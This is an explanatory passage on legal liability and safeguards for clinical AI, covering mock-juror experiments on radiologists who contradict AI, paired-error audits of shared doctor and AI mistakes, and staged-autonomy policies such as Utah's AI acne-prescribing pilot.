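When a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. Few precedents involve AI, so Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical cases, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports figures from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

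In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. Each juror read one of five versions, chosen at random. In three of them, the radiologist worked without AI, with an AI that also found nothing, or with an AI that found the abnormality. The other two added the AI's error rates. The table shows the results for the brain bleed, mostly from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

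| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and the jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed much more harshly when an AI had found it, although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. When jurors knew the AI's error rates, fewer of them ruled against radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that people who don't know the error rates tend to assume AI is always right.

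The same team's follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects jurors' judgements. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which all 282 mock jurors read that a radiologist had dismissed a brain bleed correctly flagged by an AI. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan twice did not help the patient, but it gave jurors evidence that the radiologist had made an independent judgement.

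In an earlier experiment on treatment, jurors judged a doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose after receiving AI advice and whose patient had come to harm. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that accepting the advice carried less legal risk than the researchers had expected. One of them, Stremitzer, advises doctors who are in doubt to accept the AI's recommendation. This advice is about avoiding blame after harm has happened. Stremitzer adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its recommendation, because that could prevent the harm.

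### How liability can push doctors towards a wrong answer

In Penn State's account, Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, describes the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Doctors risk a lawsuit when they dismiss an alarm, but rarely when they order an unnecessary scan.

The juror figures give a rough idea of how far this could shift decisions. If a doctor counts a missed clot as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act once the chance of a clot is above 4.8%. Suppose the doctor also weighs a miss in proportion to the chance of losing a lawsuit over it, and that the ratio is still 20 without AI.

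| AI's opinion | Jurors against the doctor after a miss | Weight of a miss | Doctor acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 20 | 4.8% |
| Alarm | 73% | 26 | 3.7% |
| All-clear | 50% | 18 | 5.3% |
| All-clear, jurors know its error rate | 33% | 12 | 7.8% |

The doctor scans a patient with a 4% chance of a clot after an AI alarm, although the scan does more harm than good, but skips a worthwhile scan for a patient with a 5% chance after an all-clear. Both percentages are the doctor's estimates after considering the AI's opinion, so fear of being sued is the only reason the lower-risk patient is scanned and the higher-risk patient is not.

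Telling jurors about error rates protects doctors who contradict the AI. But as the last row shows, it also reduces the doctor's legal risk when both the doctor and the AI miss a problem, even though the patient is no better off. The all-clear rows are less certain than the alarm row, because the difference between 56% and 50% may be due to chance.

None of these experiments measured what doctors do. The jurors read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court. The results are good evidence that an AI's opinion can affect blame, but only indirect evidence that it leads doctors to follow wrong advice.

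Doctors' organisations want the law to change. Britain's Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warns that doctors could face blame either for rejecting a good AI recommendation or for following a bad one. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that standalone software does not count as a "product" under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act makes producers liable for defects without proof of negligence, so a harmed patient has an easier case against the maker of a faulty scanner than against the maker of a faulty AI program. The Law Commission plans to review the area.

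The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 of seeking laws that protect physicians who decline an AI's recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that it wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

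Disclosure would help hospitals as well as courts. Protecting doctors whenever they reject AI advice is harder to defend, because clinicians often reject good advice, as the Kenyan trial showed. A law could instead protect doctors who recorded their own judgement and their reason for departing from the AI's. Hospitals could also use these records to learn which overrides were right.

### Auditing shared errors before an AI goes live

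A doctor who makes the same error as an AI cannot correct it. Amoei and colleagues note that the World Health Organization and the FDA have both published guidance on managing medical AI throughout its life, but that the guidance does not include a way for hospitals to measure how often doctors and AI make the same errors. They propose a paired-error audit. The hospital records the diagnoses and plans doctors make without AI, runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and checks both against the best available evidence. It then counts the cases in which both were right, only one was right, or neither was.

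In an example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The audit finds 15 cases (1.5%) in which both are wrong, 2.1 times as many. The confidence interval is 0.9% to 2.5%, or nine to 25 cases.

The hospital must set its limit in advance. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. Here that limit is between eight and nine cases, and the whole confidence interval is above it, so the AI would be rejected.

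An audit of 1,000 cases can detect a bad match in this way, but it can rarely approve a good one. To pass, an AI needs a confidence interval entirely below the limit, which with 1,000 cases means at most two shared errors. An AI whose errors were independent of the doctors' would average seven, so it would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, it would average about 143 shared errors and could have up to 145, so it would still pass only 60% of the time. If experts needed 15 minutes to determine the correct diagnosis in each case, the larger audit would take them 5,000 hours.

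Rare but deadly diseases make the problem worse. If 1% of the 1,000 patients have a lung clot, the audit includes ten clots. Suppose doctors miss 20% of clots and the AI misses 15%. If their errors are independent, the audit has a 74% chance of including no clot that both missed. Even if doctors miss every clot that the AI misses, that chance is 20%. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence about the errors that matter most. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases of serious harm, but to apply it, a hospital would probably have to collect such cases deliberately or pool them with other hospitals.

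A limit based on independence can also exclude the better AI. Suppose another model is wrong in only ten of the 1,000 cases, and the doctors are wrong in five of those. That is over five times as many shared errors as independence predicts, so this model would exceed the limit. Yet it shares fewer errors with the doctors than the independent model above (five against seven) and makes far fewer errors that only a doctor could catch (five against 68). The ratio of actual to predicted shared errors is a good guide to how much the AI's agreement should reassure a doctor. When choosing between models, a hospital should give more weight to the number of shared errors and the harm they do.

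### After the audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that once the AI is in use, doctors record their own judgement in every case before seeing the AI's. The hospital needs this step to continue the audit, even if it does not improve diagnoses by itself.

Disagreements go to an independent second clinician, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. In the example, these are 140 of the 1,000 cases. If the second clinician is right in 80% of them, 28 errors remain, and the 15 shared errors bring the total to 43, compared with 95 for the doctors alone. But disagreements are probably harder than ordinary cases, and the AI is right in 57% of them. A second clinician who did no better than that would leave no fewer errors than following the AI.

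Reviewers would also choose cases by warning signs instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. These signs include unsupported citations in the model's answers, answers that change when someone repeats the question, and patients with rare diseases or dangerous conditions.

The hospital would repeat the audit with doctors using the AI. It would then keep checking samples from everyday practice, in case shared errors become more common or doctors stop questioning the AI. Named staff would have authority to pause the system and would have to order a new audit after any important update. These repeat audits could be a heavy burden if a developer changes its models as often as Vara did during the PRAIM study.

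To do any of this, the hospital needs the AI's logs, notice of updates, and the right to run a new version without showing doctors its output. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to make these conditions of purchase.

The whole proposal is untested. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that sorts the errors of unaided clinicians and a fixed language model into these four groups using a hospital's own cases. Nobody has shown that hospitals harm fewer patients when they run such an audit.

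### A clinician in every decision, or autonomy in stages

The most familiar policy is to have a clinician approve every decision. If doctors reviewing Amoei and colleagues' 1,000 cases kept 90% of their right judgements when the AI disagreed and accepted 40% of its corrections, as assumed earlier, they would make 69 errors, slightly fewer than the 75 the AI would make alone. If they accepted only 30% of its corrections, they would make 77 errors, and patients would be slightly worse off than with the AI alone. But a clinician can also do things these totals don't count, such as examining the patient's legs, and has to answer for the decision.

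Staged autonomy reduces the clinician's role as the AI builds up a record. In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

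This is a reasonable way to test a system whose mistakes cause limited, mostly reversible harm. It would need several changes before an AI could decide alone whether a breathless patient has a lung clot.

The stages would have to depend on the number of patients who have the condition, rather than the total number of patients. If 1.2% of breathless patients have a clot, the first 500 include about six. An AI that misses 15% of clots has a 38% chance of catching all six, so a perfect record would prove very little. A hospital would need about 300 clots without a miss, or about 25,000 patients at the same prevalence, to be 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than 1% of clots.

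For life-critical decisions, reviewing the AI's choices afterwards would be too late. A doctor who finds a week later that an acne cream was unsuitable can tell the patient to stop using it, but a patient with a missed clot may already be dead. Until the AI had been shown to be reliable, it would have to run without showing its output to the doctors making the decisions.

Random samples would also be a poor way to find missed clots. In the screening example at the start, the program cleared 8,904 patients, 12 of whom had a clot. A weekly sample of 100 cleared patients would include a missed clot only about one week in eight, and the reviewer would still have to order a scan or follow up with the patient to recognise the error. The hospital would do better to track all cleared patients through later visits and death records, and to scan more of those at higher risk.

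The AI should also gain autonomy for some actions before others. If it may order a scan on its own but may not cancel one that a doctor wants, it can catch clots that doctors miss, and its own mistakes lead mainly to needless scans. Letting it send patients home is far more dangerous, and a hospital could reasonably decide never to allow that. After an important update, the AI should return to an earlier stage of autonomy.

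A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would move faster. It would have states license companies to provide care through AI, including fully autonomous AI that can diagnose and prescribe, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and receive a full one when its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

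Under such a law, an AI could begin treating patients because an office was slow, before anyone outside the company had checked its errors. Matching a prudent human on average is also a weak standard for a deadly disease, because an AI could meet it by doing better on common, mild illnesses while missing more clots than the human would.

For life-critical decisions, the better policy at present is to keep a clinician involved and use the AI to challenge the clinician's decisions. The case for letting the AI decide alone is strongest where an audit has shown that it makes fewer dangerous errors than doctors on a well-defined group of patients, or where patients would realistically have no clinician otherwise.

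### Safeguards and the evidence for them

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override the AI | AI's errors | Mixed: doctors catch some errors but also reject much good advice |
| AI alert after the doctor clears a scan | Doctor's misses | Moderate: a large observational study, without random assignment |
| AI analyses the case before seeing the doctor's opinion | AI copying the doctor's errors | Limited: later analysis of 58 cases from one randomised trial |
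| Doctor records own judgement first | Automation bias | Weak for accuracy; one mock-juror experiment suggests less blame |
| Warnings on doubtful recommendations | Accepting wrong advice | Limited: one randomised trial with planted errors |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | Errors made by only the doctor or only the AI | Limited: mainly calculation and simulation |
| Paired-error audit | Errors the doctor and AI share | Untested |
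| New audit after updates | Loss of accuracy, growing overlap | Good evidence that accuracy changes; the remedy is untested |
| Staged autonomy | AI's errors before wide use | No results yet for life-critical decisions |
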